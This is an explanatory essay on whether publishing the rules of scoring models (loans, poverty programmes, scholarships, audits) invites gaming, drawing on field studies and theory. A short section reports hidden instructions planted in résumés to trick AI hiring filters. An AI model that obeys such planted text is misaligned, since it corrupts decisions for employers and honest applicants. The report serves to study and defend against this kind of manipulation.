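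A lender might check only the doubtful applications, because checking every one would be expensive. *When In Doubt, Abstain* (Alkarmi, Huang and Liu, 2025) studies a model that can decline to decide when its confidence is low, and people who can change only how they appear to it. A decision-maker who uses this option optimally never does worse than one without it. The option can also deter cheating, because people have to fake enough to get past the doubtful range as well as the cutoff.

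People can also game a causal feature without lying, by changing it temporarily. A large card debt may well make someone more likely to default. An applicant could borrow from a relative, pay off the card the week before applying, and run the balance up again once the loan arrives. The lender sees a true figure for the day of the application, but repayment depends on the debt during the next two years. Averaging the balance over the past year would make this much harder.

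Even a lasting change may raise a score by too much. Bücker and colleagues' scorecard gives more points for low card use, but people who use their cards less may repay more often partly because careful people keep their balances low. If so, someone who pays down the card becomes a better borrower, but by less than the score implies.

### A test for harmful gaming

Companies and governments often argue that they can't explain their models because people would game them. Cofone and Strandburg think this risk is real in far fewer cases than the argument suggests. They propose asking three questions about a model's inputs: how closely they track what the decision-maker ideally wants to know, how easily people can alter them, and whether altering them leads to wrong decisions. These are plausible answers for a lender that wants to know who will repay:

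| Input | How closely does it track repayment? | How easily can applicants alter it? | Would altering it lead to wrong decisions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of credit cards | Loosely | Easily, by returning one for a month | Yes |
| Card balance on the day of application | Fairly closely | Easily, for anyone who can borrow elsewhere for a week | Yes, if the balance goes back up |
| Bills paid on time over two years | Closely | Only by paying them | Rarely |
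| Age, taken from official records | Loosely | Not at all | No, because nobody can alter it |

Only the first two inputs give the lender much reason to worry about gaming. Age is a loose proxy that nobody can game, so the lender could tell applicants that it counts without creating this risk. Applicants could then object if they thought its use was unfair.

The first two questions are connected because an input that closely tracks what the decision-maker wants to know is usually hard to fake. Cofone and Strandburg imagine a model that looks for drug smugglers among people who buy plane tickets with cash at the last minute. Smugglers could switch to buying tickets by credit card two weeks ahead, but this would make smuggling harder if they pay cash to avoid leaving a record and buy late because that is how their business works.

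Cofone and Strandburg also argue that complicated models are difficult to game, because people would have to understand how the inputs combine and change several of them together. This is a good argument for general descriptions of a model, but a weaker one for explanations of individual decisions. If a bank tells a rejected applicant that lower card use would have got them the loan, the applicant doesn't have to understand the model, because the bank has already found a single change that is enough. This advice helps applicants improve if they can reduce their debt for good, but it also lets those who can reduce it only for a week game the model.

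The third question allows for improvement, and also for people who correct a model's mistakes by fooling it. If a hiring model marks applicants down for names common in a minority group, an applicant who uses a different name may get a fairer and more accurate decision. Cofone and Strandburg extend this to a parole board that cares only about violent crime but uses a model that predicts any new arrest. If a prisoner who isn't violent hides a drug addiction from the model, the lie leads to the right decision. But a violent prisoner could tell the same lie, and the board couldn't tell them apart.

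A lender can use its own records to see how closely an input tracks repayment, and it can often estimate how difficult the input is to change. It is much harder to know whether people who changed the input would still default. The lender can't learn this from its records unless they include applicants who knew about the rule and responded to it.

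## How much gaming has followed disclosure in practice?

Few records exist of how people behave once they know the rule used to judge them. The most detailed come from poverty programmes in Colombia and Indonesia and from an experiment with phone users in Kenya.

### Colombia's poverty score

In the 1990s the Colombian government wanted to give subsidised health insurance to the poor. Municipal staff went door to door asking about each family's home, utilities, schooling, work and income. A computer program then used a points system, much like the lender's scorecard, to turn the answers to about 24 questions into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. In towns, families with 47 points or fewer qualified.

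*Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2010) studied the records of about 18 million people interviewed between 1994 and 2003. Sometime after July 1997, the national planning agency explained the formula to municipal officials in a presentation and a pamphlet. Until then, the number of people at each score had changed smoothly around the cutoff of 47. From 1998, scores clustered just below the cutoff, and by 2001 the drop in the number of people at 47 was nearly twice as large as in 1998.

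Camacho and Conover ruled out several innocent explanations. The formula doesn't naturally produce more scores just below 47 than just above it. A 1999 recession made many people poorer, but household surveys that didn't affect benefits showed no drop at the cutoff, even in 2003.

They then looked for families with almost exactly the same answers as others in the same town and month, and flagged about 415,000 people in places where this was unusually common. Of these, 97% scored below 47, compared with half of the people in a 1993 national survey, and 91% were interviewed after 1997. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people on a single day and gave them all a score of 31. These people lived in different neighbourhoods, but their answers about schooling, earnings and possessions were identical, and the same supervisor, coordinator and data entry person handled all the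 interviews.

This evidence points mainly to local officials, because 45,000 people across a town could hardly have copied one another's answers without a supervisor noticing. In most records the score matches the answers, so whoever cheated had usually changed the answers rather than entered a false score. An official who knew the formula could find one set of answers that scored below 47 and use it repeatedly. Families could cheat too, and there were stories of people hiding their belongings or borrowing children.

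Officials also had a motive, since insuring more people could win votes for the mayor's party. The drop at the cutoff was 0.18 standard deviations larger where the winner's margin in the previous mayoral election was 18 percentage points narrower. This effect is modest and based on 132 observations, but it fits the political explanation because Camacho and Conover found it only in the six months before an election. The drop was slightly smaller in places with more community organisations or higher newspaper circulation, where cheating was probably riskier.

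By a rough calculation, officials and others changed the scores of about three million people, at a cost of about 7% of the health and social security budget. Some of these people may have needed help even though the formula put them above 47, in which case the false score would have corrected a mistake in the formula. But if they got insurance through political connections, poorer people probably lost out.

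This case doesn't isolate the effect of disclosure, though agencies that refuse to disclose their formulas could cite it. At first, many Colombians thought that an interview was enough to qualify, and some mayors held more interviews before elections. People gradually learned that they needed a low score. Officials therefore gained a reason to lower scores at around the time they learned how to do it. The government had also explained the formula to the officials who ran the system, so the case is much weaker evidence of what happens when a decision-maker explains a model to the people being judged.

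### Hidden televisions in Indonesia

Indonesia also scores households by their homes and possessions. It has never published its formula, but people can see which possessions the government asks about. In *The (lack of) distortionary effects of proxy-means tests*, Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues (2020) tested whether seeing these questions is enough to change what people buy or say they own.

In 2015 the government visited 25 million households to decide who should receive benefits. The researchers had the questionnaire vary at random between the country's 34 provinces. In 16 provinces, staff asked about flat-screen televisions, and in the other 18 they asked about the number of rooms, according to *The Impact of Social Program Targeting Strategies on Reported and Actual Asset*, a summary by the poverty research network J-PAL. They also asked about either mobile phone SIM cards or modern toilets.

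Six months later, a separate national survey asked people everywhere about all four. In the provinces where the questionnaire had mentioned televisions, the share of households that reported owning a flat-screen television was 1.7 percentage points lower, a fall of about 15% from the baseline of 11%. The difference had disappeared after another year.

Banerjee and colleagues obtained sales figures from shops and found no fall in television sales in the provinces where the question had been asked. They estimate that changes in what people reported, rather than in what they owned, account for at least 96% of the drop in reported ownership. They also checked the number of active SIM cards with phone companies and found no detectable change, nor was there one in people's reports about SIM cards, rooms or toilets.

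The researchers suspect that people singled out televisions because these seemed most likely to count against them. The formula used none of the added questions, and the later survey had no influence on benefits, so households gained nothing by hiding their televisions from it. People may have lied more often in the original interviews, when the answers seemed to matter, but the researchers can't tell from the experiment because staff asked about televisions in only some provinces.

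Banerjee and colleagues contrast this with the window taxes of eighteenth- and nineteenth-century England and Scotland, which led owners to board up windows because they knew that each one counted. The Indonesian questionnaire covered 34 features of a home and its contents, and nobody outside the government knew how much each one counted. Going without a television would have been a real sacrifice for an uncertain gain, but a household could leave its television out of its answers without giving anything up.

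### Paying people for how they use their phones

*Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) compares the same model with and without disclosure, which neither of the studies above does. Its participants were 1,557 smartphone owners in Kenya, where many lenders decide on small loans by analysing how applicants use their phones.

Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they built an app that recorded phone use and paid rewards. In some weeks it offered a participant up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if it predicted from their phone use that they had a high income. Other offers rewarded people for appearing to have other characteristics, such as intelligence. The researchers had measured these characteristics beforehand, so they could compare what the app paid each person with what it should have paid. They told some participants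 only what the app was predicting. Others also saw how much each call or text would add to or subtract from their reward, and got a calculator to work out their earnings.

Some of the rewards came from an ordinary model, trained on weeks when nobody had a reason to change their behaviour. Others came from a model built to expect gaming, which the researchers estimated in four steps:

1. They recorded how people used their phones without rewards.
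2. They offered randomly chosen rewards for single behaviours, such as 12 shillings for every incoming call, and measured how much people responded.
3. From the responses, they estimated how costly each behaviour was to change. They assumed that this cost rises with the square of the change.
4. They chose the weights that would give the most accurate guesses after people had responded to those weights.

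Suppose a model pays *w* for each unit of a behaviour, and changing the behaviour by *d* units costs a person ½*cd*², where *c* is higher for behaviours that are harder to change. The person gains most from a change of

*d* = *w* / *c*

The ordinary income model subtracted 0.395 US cents for every text sent, and the estimated *c* for texts was 0.035. A typical person would therefore send about 11 fewer texts a week. The model added 0.625 cents for every outgoing call, but *c* for calls was 0.48, so the same person would make only about one more call.

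People near the top of the range in gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as people near the bottom, so once they respond to the model, the number of texts they send partly measures how good they are at gaming. Changing every payment by the same amount can't correct for this, as it could if everybody sent 11 fewer texts. The second model therefore cut the penalty for texts from 0.395 cents to 0.107, but reduced the reward for calls only to 0.542. It also replaced incoming texts with evening texts, which were harder to change.

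Across all the characteristics, the ordinary model's typical error was $3.78 when its weights were secret and $4.64 when participants knew them, an increase of 23%. The model built on the assumption that participants would game it had a typical error of $4.13 when its weights were disclosed. This is 9.3% more than the ordinary model's error under secrecy, so switching models avoided more than half of the increase in error from disclosure.

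The participants gamed the model by using their phones differently, since the app recorded what they did. About 75% of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the direction the model rewarded when participants knew the weights, compared with 39% when they knew only what the app was predicting. Most of the individual estimates are imprecise, but the difference suggests that people needed to know the weights to game the model effectively.

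The 23% figure is not a reliable guide to how much accuracy a lender would lose by explaining its model. When the target was income, disclosure raised the ordinary model's error by only about 4%, and the difference between the two disclosed models could be due to chance. Phone use explained only about 3% of the differences in participants' incomes, so there was little accuracy to lose. Some of the other targets were measures of phone use, such as the number of texts sent in an earlier week, and were probably much easier to fake.

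The experiment also made gaming unusually attractive. Participants had a calculator and could keep the money, whereas borrowers have to repay their loans. But real borrowers may have months to experiment, and some want much larger sums.

### A scholarship with a published cutoff

Disclosure can also lead people to improve. In October 2014 Colombia announced Ser Pilo Paga, a programme that paid full tuition at selective universities. Students needed at least 310 out of 500 in the national school-leaving exam and a low enough score on a later version of the poverty index. The rewards were large and both cutoffs were public.

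*Targeting Social Assistance*, by Londoño-Vélez, Rodríguez and colleagues, reports that about 10,000 of the 2014 candidates below the poverty cutoff scored at least 318 on the exam, which they took before the scholarship was announced. A year later, nearly 16,200 did. Londoño-Vélez and colleagues attribute the growth in applicants to younger students working harder. If studying for the exam taught them something useful, publishing the target encouraged improvement rather than gaming.

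But it strained the budget, and the government raised the exam cutoff to 318 in 2015, 342 in 2016 and 348 in 2017. A student with 340 points would have qualified in 2015 but not in 2016. Good candidates again had to do more because others had responded to the rule, but this time the others had also become better candidates.

The poverty score was easier to manipulate than the exam. The share of exam candidates below the poverty cutoff rose from 45% in 2012 to 53% in 2014, before the scholarship existed, and then to 62% in 2017. The later increase may therefore not reflect gaming, but Londoño-Vélez and colleagues did not test for manipulation, so some families of strong students may have arranged to look poorer.

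### Hidden instructions in job applications

Some job applicants try to influence automated screening without any explanation from the employer. Duke University's *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* reports that at least 1% of 200,000 résumés from a popular hiring platform contained hidden instructions intended to trick the AI system that filters applicants. The researchers say the practice is growing quickly as tutorials, templates and videos spread online.

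These applicants only need to know that an AI will read their résumé, so a decision-maker can face gaming even if it has disclosed nothing about how its model weighs the inputs. Adding hidden instructions takes almost no effort and is unrelated to how well someone would do the job, which makes it a clear case of gaming. The count doesn't measure how many of the applicants got further because of the instructions.

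### What makes gaming likely

These cases differ in too many ways for a controlled comparison, but the two Colombian programmes suggest that the ease of faking the inputs matters more than the size of the reward. Both had a sharp cutoff and a valuable reward. Students could raise their exam results by studying, while officials could lower a poverty score just by entering false answers, with little risk that anyone would check them.

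A sharp cutoff still makes gaming more tempting for people close to it, as in the example of the lender with a 600-point cutoff. But the model in Kenya had no cutoff, and each change in behaviour generally earned a little more money. People gamed it because their texting was so easy to change. Indonesian households could also easily hide a television, but they didn't know how much it counted, and most apparently reported theirs as before.

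A loan is a large reward and lenders usually have a cutoff, so a lender's risk of gaming depends mostly on how easily someone can fake the model's inputs. A broker or loan officer who earns a commission on every approved loan has a similar motive to the Colombian officials', and sees enough decisions to learn the rule even if applicants never do. The lender can check for this as Camacho and Conover did, by looking at whether scores bunch on the accepted side of the cutoff and whether the same answers keep coming from the same office.

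## Does keeping a model secret prevent gaming?

Secrecy can reduce gaming. In the Kenyan phone experiment, knowing the weights seemed to make people much better at gaming the model. But people who don't know a rule still respond to what they think it is, and a good applicant who guesses wrong may miss out on a loan. A lender deciding whether secrecy is worthwhile has to compare the gaming it prevents with the mistakes it causes.

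### When vague incentives work

In 1830 the philosopher Jeremy Bentham argued that candidates for the civil service should not know which parts of the syllabus their exam would cover, so that they would have to study all of it. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, worked out when such vagueness is useful. They give the example of the *U.S. News* ranking of American law schools, which uses a public formula. Some schools cut their number of full-time students to raise their median test score, or created make-work jobs for their own graduates to improve their employment figures.

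In their model, an employer wants a worker to put effort into two tasks, but only the worker knows which one is easier for them. Pay rises at a fixed rate with performance on each task. If workers know the rates, no set of rates gets both kinds of worker to do some of each task, even if workers can choose among several sets. The employer can instead announce two pay formulas, each favouring a different task, and pick one at random without telling the worker which. Workers who dislike risk will then do some of both tasks to protect their pay.

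Suppose a worker has ten hours and can answer ten emails or eight phone calls an hour. If the employer pays €1 for each, the worker earns most by answering only emails. Now suppose the employer will toss a coin at the end of the day to decide whether to pay €2 for each email or €2 for each call. A worker who answers only emails earns €200 or nothing. One who spends five hours on each earns €100 or €80, which is €10 less on average but much safer.

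Ederer and colleagues proved that a clear scheme is better than a vague one in any of three situations, which the example can illustrate. If the employer knows that the worker is faster at emails, it can pay €1.25 for each call and make the tasks equally rewarding without a coin toss. If the worker doesn't mind risk, the coin toss won't stop them from answering only emails. And if the employer doesn't much care whether anyone answers the phone, it has no reason to use a vague scheme, which costs more because workers want higher pay in return for the risk.

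The vague scheme does better than every clear linear scheme when the worker finds one task only slightly easier than the other. It also does better when the worker strongly dislikes risk and luck has little effect on measured performance, or when luck affects both tasks in much the same way, so that spreading effort across them would do little to even out the luck.

*Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) compares exams to speed traps and concludes that when students find learning hard, schools should announce exactly what they will test. Suppose an exam covers 10 of 100 topics, and students think each correct answer is worth ten hours of study. If the school keeps the topics secret, each topic has a one in ten chance of coming up, so learning it is worth one hour. A student who needs half an hour per topic will learn all 100, and a student who needs two hours will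 learn none. If the school announces the topics, both students will learn just those ten.

Both arguments depend on people knowing roughly what might count. Bentham's candidates have a syllabus, and the worker in Ederer and colleagues' model knows both pay formulas. Loan applicants who know that a lender looks at payment records, debts and income might likewise try to improve all three. But an applicant who can improve only one is more like the slow learner, and needs to know which one matters.

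### The price of opacity

Ghalme, Nair and colleagues study what happens when people have to guess the rule in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*. They define the price of opacity as

price of opacity = error rate when people respond to their guess − error rate when people respond to the real rule

The decision-maker uses the same rule in both cases, and chose it on the assumption that people would know it.

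For example, the lender with the 650-point cutoff wants to accept everyone who starts at 600 or above. It set the cutoff higher because applicants will buy up to 50 points at a cost of 2 each. A good applicant who starts at 620 and knows the cutoff will buy 30 points for 60 and get the loan. If the cutoff is secret and the applicant believes it is 600, they will buy no points, and the lender will refuse them. The same happens if they believe it is 700, because 80 points would cost more than the loan is worth to them.

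Small mistakes can have large effects. Suppose there are 200 applicants, one at each score from 500 to 699, and they all share the same belief about the cutoff:

| What applicants believe the cutoff is | Lowest starting score that gets a loan | Good applicants refused | Price of opacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 650 (correct) | 600 | 0 | 0 |
| 640 | 650 | 50 | 25 percentage points |
| 660 | 610 | 10 | 5 percentage points |

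Only ten of the original scores, those from 640 to 649, pass the imagined cutoff of 640 but not the real one. But another 40 good applicants raise their scores to exactly 640, and all of them miss the real cutoff. Guessing too high does less damage here, because people who overshoot still get their loans.

The price of opacity can also be negative. Suppose the lender ignored gaming and set its cutoff at 600. If it published the cutoff, the 50 weak applicants who start between 550 and 599 would all get loans. If it kept the cutoff secret and everyone believed it was 590, those applicants would all fall short, and the lender would make no mistakes. Secrecy can therefore help a lender whose rule doesn't account for gaming, but only if applicants guess wrong in a way that benefits the lender.

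Ghalme and colleagues proved that a wrong guess about the rule can change a decision only from acceptance to refusal, because people who know the real rule get accepted whenever the changes needed are worth making. Secrecy therefore makes a lender more accurate only if most of the people refused because of it are weak applicants. Suppose the published rule would make mistakes in 5% of cases, and wrong guesses change 12% of decisions. At most 5 of those 12 percentage points can be corrected mistakes, so at least 7 must be new ones, and secrecy raises the error rate by at least 2 points. In general, secrecy raises the error rate (a positive "price of opacity") whenever the share of changed decisions is more than twice the published rule's error rate.

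They also ran simulations with 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, a website where people lend to one another. Each simulated applicant saw some past decisions, guessed the rule from them, and changed facts such as card use and the amount requested. When applicants saw few past decisions, secrecy reduced the lender's accuracy by about nine percentage points, and the lender refused roughly half of the good applicants it would have accepted if they had known the rule. When applicants saw 4,096 past decisions, secrecy still reduced accuracy by about four points. These figures depend on assumptions about how people would respond, and applicants were classed as "good" based on their Prosper risk score, not on whether they had repaid.

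### Friends and advisers

A secret rule favours people who can find out about it. Ghalme and colleagues used Prosper's social network to estimate what applicants could have learned from their friends and their friends' friends. One simulated applicant knew people whom the lender had accepted and others whom it had refused, so she guessed the rule well and correctly left her application unchanged. Another would also have got a loan without changing anything, but the lender had refused all but one of her contacts, which misled her into making changes that lost her the loan.

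Other people can pay for the information. Suppose an adviser charges 30 to reveal the 650-point cutoff in the example. An applicant who starts at 620 spends 90 in total, which is still less than the 100 the loan is worth to them. Good applicants who start between 600 and 614 would have to spend more than 100, so they give up, while someone with the same score whose friend tells them the cutoff still gets the loan.

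Advisers can learn a secret rule from a model's decisions, because each decision reveals something about where the model's boundary lies (Gaikwad 2026, *Information Design Against Gaming and Learning Adversaries*). If a cutoff could be any of 256 values, someone who can submit test applications needs only eight to find it, because each one halves the possibilities. A real lender's rule is harder to find, because it uses many inputs and the lender may notice test applications. Even so, brokers who handle hundreds of applications have a much better chance than someone who applies once. Campaigners in Germany have also asked the public to donate their data to help work out the secret formula behind the SCHUFA credit score.

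Secrecy is thus least effective against professionals who want to game a model, and most effective at confusing ordinary applicants.

### Learning from past rules

People may also expect a secret rule to resemble earlier ones. Universities often publish past cutoffs, and students may aim for last year's. In *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, Shao, Xie and Yang (2025) study a decision-maker that judges people one after another and can change its rule each time. People know the past rules but not the current one, so they respond to a weighted average of the past rules. The weight is 1 for the latest rule, γ for the one before it, γ² for the one before that, and so on. People consider little except the latest rule when γ is close to 0, and weigh all the past rules almost equally when it is close to 1.

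Suppose an employer has long accepted one professional certificate, then realises it should accept a different one instead. Each applicant has time to get only one. If the employer announces the change, good applicants will bring the new certificate. If it keeps the change secret and γ is 0.9, the old rule outweighs the new one until seven people have applied under the new one. The first seven good applicants therefore bring the old certificate, and the employer wrongly rejects them. If γ is 0.99, it wrongly rejects the first 69.

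Shao and colleagues proved that secrecy can multiply the worst-case number of mistakes by roughly 1/(1−γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. A decision-maker considering only a few possible rules can avoid most of this increase by choosing cautiously among them.

In other settings, the number of mistakes grows with the number of different profiles that people can make look the same. Suppose ten kinds of applicant can rearrange their accounts to produce the same credit file. If a lender refuses someone with that file and later learns that this was a mistake, it can't tell which of the ten kinds it should have accepted. It may make many more similar mistakes before it finds out.

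This second problem can also arise when the rule is published. Researchers usually assume that applicants who know they can't get accepted leave their files alone, so the lender sees what they are really like. If these applicants change their files anyway, the number of mistakes grows in the same way as when people have to guess a secret rule and change their files in the false hope of a loan.

The proofs assume that the decision-maker doesn't choose its rules at random, and that at least one of the rules it is considering would judge everyone correctly after people responded to it. They also assume that it learns the truth about everyone, including the people it refused, but lenders don't find out whether the applicants they refused would have repaid.

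A worst-case bound applies to the hardest possible sequence of applicants. It shows that a decision-maker can't guarantee fewer mistakes, but a typical lender wouldn't necessarily make ten times as many under secrecy, or even any more. If a lender has already found the right rule and keeps using it, people who respond to past rules will soon be responding to the current one too. Secrecy is more likely to cause mistakes when rules change often. For example, when Colombia's scholarship programme kept raising its exam cutoff, a student who had aimed for the previous year's cutoff could easily have fallen short.

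### When a firm gains from openness

In *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users* (2020), later published in *Management Science*, Wang, Huang, Jasin and Singh compare how an employer and its job applicants fare when the employer's model is secret and when it is public. They find that the employer gains from publishing the model under a broad set of conditions, and that publishing it sometimes makes its predictions more accurate.

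A model can predict better once people can game it. Suppose an employer looks at applicants' portfolios, which anyone can copy almost for free, and at the result of an optional test. Preparing for the test costs a strong candidate 20 and a weak one 120, and the job is worth 100 to both. If the employer doesn't say what counts, few people take the test, and the employer has to rely mainly on portfolios. If it announces that both count, everyone copies a good portfolio, so portfolios become useless. But all the strong candidates take the test and none of the weak ones do, so the employer can tell them apart perfectly.

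The employer gains in this example, but every strong candidate has to spend 20. If weak candidates could also pass by spending 20, the employer would learn nothing from the test. Employers may have other reasons for secrecy. The study didn't consider privacy or competition, according to a summary from Carnegie Mellon University, where Huang works.

A decision-maker can also reveal part of the truth. Shao and colleagues describe research by Cohen and colleagues (2024) in which it publishes a set of possible rules that includes the real one. Suppose a lender that wants applicants who start at 600 or above has set its cutoff at 630. Applicants think that 630, 680, 730 and 780 are equally likely:

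| What the lender says | Chance that 630 is enough, according to applicants | Lowest starting score that gets a loan |
|---|---|---|
| The cutoff is 630 | 100% | 580 |
| The cutoff is 630 or 680 | 50% | 605 |
| Nothing | 25% | 618 |

The partial statement comes closest to what the lender wants, since full disclosure lets in weak applicants and silence discourages good ones. It works because applicants value a half chance of a loan at 50, which is enough to pay for 25 points. The lender could avoid all mistakes by publishing a cutoff of 650 instead, but an applicant who started at 620 would then have to spend 60 rather than 20. The partial statement still wastes some money, because applicants who start a little below 680 will pay to reach it. It will also stop working once people notice that everyone with 630 points gets a loan.

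### Gaming as an excuse

Secrecy also protects a decision-maker from criticism, because outsiders can't see how poor its model is. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) argues that this protection gives decision-makers a reason to exaggerate the danger of gaming.

A principal-agent problem arises when someone acts on another's behalf, has different interests, and is hard to supervise. Cofone and Strandburg treat public agencies as agents of the public. They treat private lenders and employers the same way, because laws against discrimination give them duties to the public. Improving a model costs a lender money, while much of the harm from a poor model falls on applicants who are wrongly refused. A lender that wants to hide a careless or biased model is unlikely to admit it, but it can justify secrecy by saying that applicants would cheat if they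 knew how the model worked.

They propose that organisations making important decisions should publish how often their models make each kind of mistake in each group. Knowing that a lender refuses 20% of good payers doesn't help anybody get a loan, so publishing these figures creates no risk of gaming. Each group needs its own figures because an overall average can hide large differences. In their example, a model that is right 90% of the time overall is right 97% of the time for one group but only 65% for another.

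A lopsided pattern would create a presumption in favour of disclosure, so the organisation would have to either justify the pattern or reveal more about the model. Some imbalances are easy to justify. Criminal courts, for example, should acquit guilty people more often than they convict innocent ones.

Cofone and Strandburg also use a model's mistakes to judge whether a fear of gaming is believable. The fear is less believable if the model is almost always right, because it probably relies on inputs that are hard to fake, or if it is very often wrong, because it has little accuracy to lose. If a lender accepts many applicants who won't repay and refuses few who would, it already seems to tolerate the kind of mistake that gaming would add, so Cofone and Strandburg would be suspicious of its objection to disclosure. The fear is more plausible if the lender accepts few applicants who won't repay.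 But such a lender may also refuse many who would, and they could use an explanation to correct its mistakes.

This proposal is hard to apply to lending because a lender never learns how many good payers it refuses. Cofone and Strandburg would let the lender estimate that number, perhaps from test data, and would count a failure to provide an estimate against it. But a lender's test data come only from people it accepted. Lending to a small random sample of the people it would otherwise refuse would produce a better estimate, though some of those loans would not be repaid. Groups that repay at different rates will also usually have different error rates, even if a given score corresponds to the same chance of repayment in each group, so many honest lenders would have to justify themselves.

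### When the fear is sound

Cofone and Strandburg accept that disclosure would sometimes ruin a good model. They imagine that police have found a hideout used only by members of a gang. Going in or out of it is almost perfect evidence of membership, but if the gang learned that the police were watching, it could meet somewhere else. The police make few mistakes, so their error rates raise no suspicion, and to justify secrecy they would only have to explain why the gang could so easily break its connection to the hideout.

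In a harder, hypothetical case, a tax office can audit 1,000 of 100,000 tax returns, and 5,000 of the returns contain false claims. The office has noticed that people who make up donations tend to use round numbers. By auditing returns with round numbers, it catches 700 cheats, whereas a random selection would catch about 50. If the office published its method, cheats would write €487 instead of €500.

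The office has good reason to fear gaming, but it fails to audit 86% of cheats, while it audits only 0.3% of honest taxpayers. It can't afford more audits, and even a perfect method would miss 4,000 cheats. Cofone and Strandburg's reasoning would suggest instead that an office that lets so many cheats escape isn't very worried about gaming. The office could overcome this presumption by showing its budget and explaining how easily people can change the numbers. It would have to do this in confidence, since a public explanation would reveal the method.

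Now suppose 240 of the 300 honest people the office audits are self-employed, although self-employed people file only a fifth of the honest returns. An honest self-employed person is then 16 times as likely to be audited as any other honest taxpayer. Perhaps self-employed people have more expenses that they can only estimate, and so use round numbers more often. The office has as much reason to fear gaming as before, but it now also has a disparity to justify, and Cofone and Strandburg's presumption rightly draws attention to it.

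Publishing the method would still be a bad remedy, because the office would lose its best way of catching cheats. Cofone and Strandburg concede that a secret model people could game is sometimes the best option, when a better one would be too difficult or expensive to build. In such cases, they propose that an oversight body examine the model.

Error rates are therefore better evidence of whether someone should examine a model than of whether people would game it. To judge the risk of gaming, the examiner has to look at how easily people could fake the inputs. The tax office could defend keeping its interest in round numbers secret, because taxpayers could easily report less rounded figures. It couldn't use that argument to keep secret a check of declared wages against employers' records, because taxpayers can't alter those records.

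## What can be disclosed when full disclosure would invite gaming?

Cofone and Strandburg treat disclosure as several separate choices: what to reveal, to whom, when, and on what legal grounds. A decision-maker with good reason to hide its model's weights may have no reason to hide anything else. For example, the tax office could hide its interest in round numbers from taxpayers but show it to an oversight body, and publish how many honest people it audits in each group.

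### What to reveal

A lender could reveal five things about its scorecard, listed here roughly from safest to riskiest:

| What the lender reveals | What an applicant can do with it | What an auditor can do with it | What a fraudster can do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and data sources | Check the credit agency's records for mistakes | Ask whether past borrowers resemble today's applicants | Almost nothing |
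| Error rates by group | See whether the lender refuses more good payers in their group | Recount the errors and demand a justification | Nothing |
| Main factors | Try to improve on all of them | Question a factor, such as postcode | Learn which facts are worth faking, but not by how much |
| Reasons for one decision | Correct a mistake, or change what counted against them | Test whether the reasons match the model | Fake that fact and reapply |
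| Weights and cutoff | Calculate their own score | Recalculate any decision | Find the cheapest fake that works |

The order is only a guide, because some inputs are much easier to fake than others. The lender could safely publish the exact weight it gives to age, but even disclosing that it uses the card balance on the day of application might invite gaming. Cofone and Strandburg suggest that, where necessary, decision-makers publish only the parts of a model that people can't game and show the rest to an oversight body.

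Some disclosures are safe from gaming but too vague to be useful. If an employer says that its hiring model follows a principle of fairness, nobody can tell whether the training data favoured one group. Cofone and Strandburg would also want to know where the data came from, whom they represent, and what the model is unsuitable for. For example, a recruitment model might work less well for people with unusual careers. An applicant who knew this could ask for a person to read their CV, but knowing it wouldn't help anyone fake a CV.

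Naming the main factors works best when preparing for them is worthwhile in itself. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen et al., 2024) gives the example of a technology firm that tells candidates its interviews will cover lists and binary trees, two ways of organising data. Candidates who study these topics become better programmers, and they can't memorise the answers as long as the firm keeps the questions secret.

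### Who should know, and when

Cofone and Strandburg consider public disclosure the best option, but the public includes people who want to game the model and competitors who want to copy it. A decision-maker can instead show the riskier details to independent auditors, a government agency, or a court that orders everyone involved to keep them confidential. Unions and public interest groups could also inspect a model on behalf of the people it is used to judge.

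These intermediaries have their own interests. An auditor paid by the lender may want the lender's business again next year, and a government agency is a more convincing check on a bank than on another part of the government. Intermediaries also need to understand both lending and data science. Cofone and Strandburg's presumption in favour of disclosure would work in stages, starting with low-risk facts such as data sources and error rates.

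The lender can also choose between publishing its rule before people apply and explaining it only to people it has refused. Suppose two applicants each have 610 points, but one has had that score for years and the other had 570 until they paid down a card last week. If the lender had published its rule in advance, the two applications might look identical. If it had explained the rule only after refusing the second applicant at 570, it would have the original application on file and could see what had changed.

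*Off-Policy Evaluation with Strategic Agents via Local Disclosure* (Vo, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) uses these before-and-after records to estimate how people would respond to a different lending rule. The method assumes that refused applicants either follow one of the lender's recommendations or change nothing. Real applicants may try something else, and those who heard about the rule from a friend may have changed their inputs before they first applied.

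### Counterfactual explanations and recourse

A counterfactual explanation describes the smallest change to an application that would have reversed the decision. If *x* is the original application and *c*(*x*, *x*′) is the effort of changing it to *x*′, the explanation is the *x*′ that the model accepts with the lowest *c*(*x*, *x*′). Recourse is advice to a rejected applicant on what to change to be accepted.

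A counterfactual explanation can differ from good recourse because changing one input may affect others. A bank could correctly tell an applicant with 485 points that lower card use would have raised their score to 506. But if the model also uses savings, paying off the card from a savings account could lose the applicant the points they had just gained. Good recourse would take this into account.

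A lender might instead publish a simplified version of its model and let applicants work out what to do. In *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning*, Vo, Chau and colleagues (2025) use car insurance to show how this can leave people worse off. Suppose a simplified explanation suggests that fitting an €80 tracking device will cut a driver's premium by €120. If the premium falls by only €50, a driver who acts on the explanation loses €30. Vo and colleagues prove that such an explanation can be safe for everyone, whatever their costs, only if it never overstates the benefit of a change that would really lower the price.

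One test used 100 simulated people whose price was *x*⁴ − *x*² + 1, where *x* was a single personal characteristic. LIME, a popular method that approximates a model near one case with a simpler model, led 95% of them to make themselves worse off. A more flexible approximation, which used a curve instead of a straight line, led 49% to do so.

A straight-line approximation of a price can mislead people. For example, at *x* = 0.5 the price is 0.81 and falling at a rate of 0.5 per unit. A line with that slope predicts that increasing *x* by *d* units will save 0.5*d*. If the change costs 0.25*d*², the best choice according to the line is *d* = 1. But the actual price starts to rise again at about *x* = 0.7, so a person who makes this change pays 0.25 and their price rises from 0.81 to 3.81.

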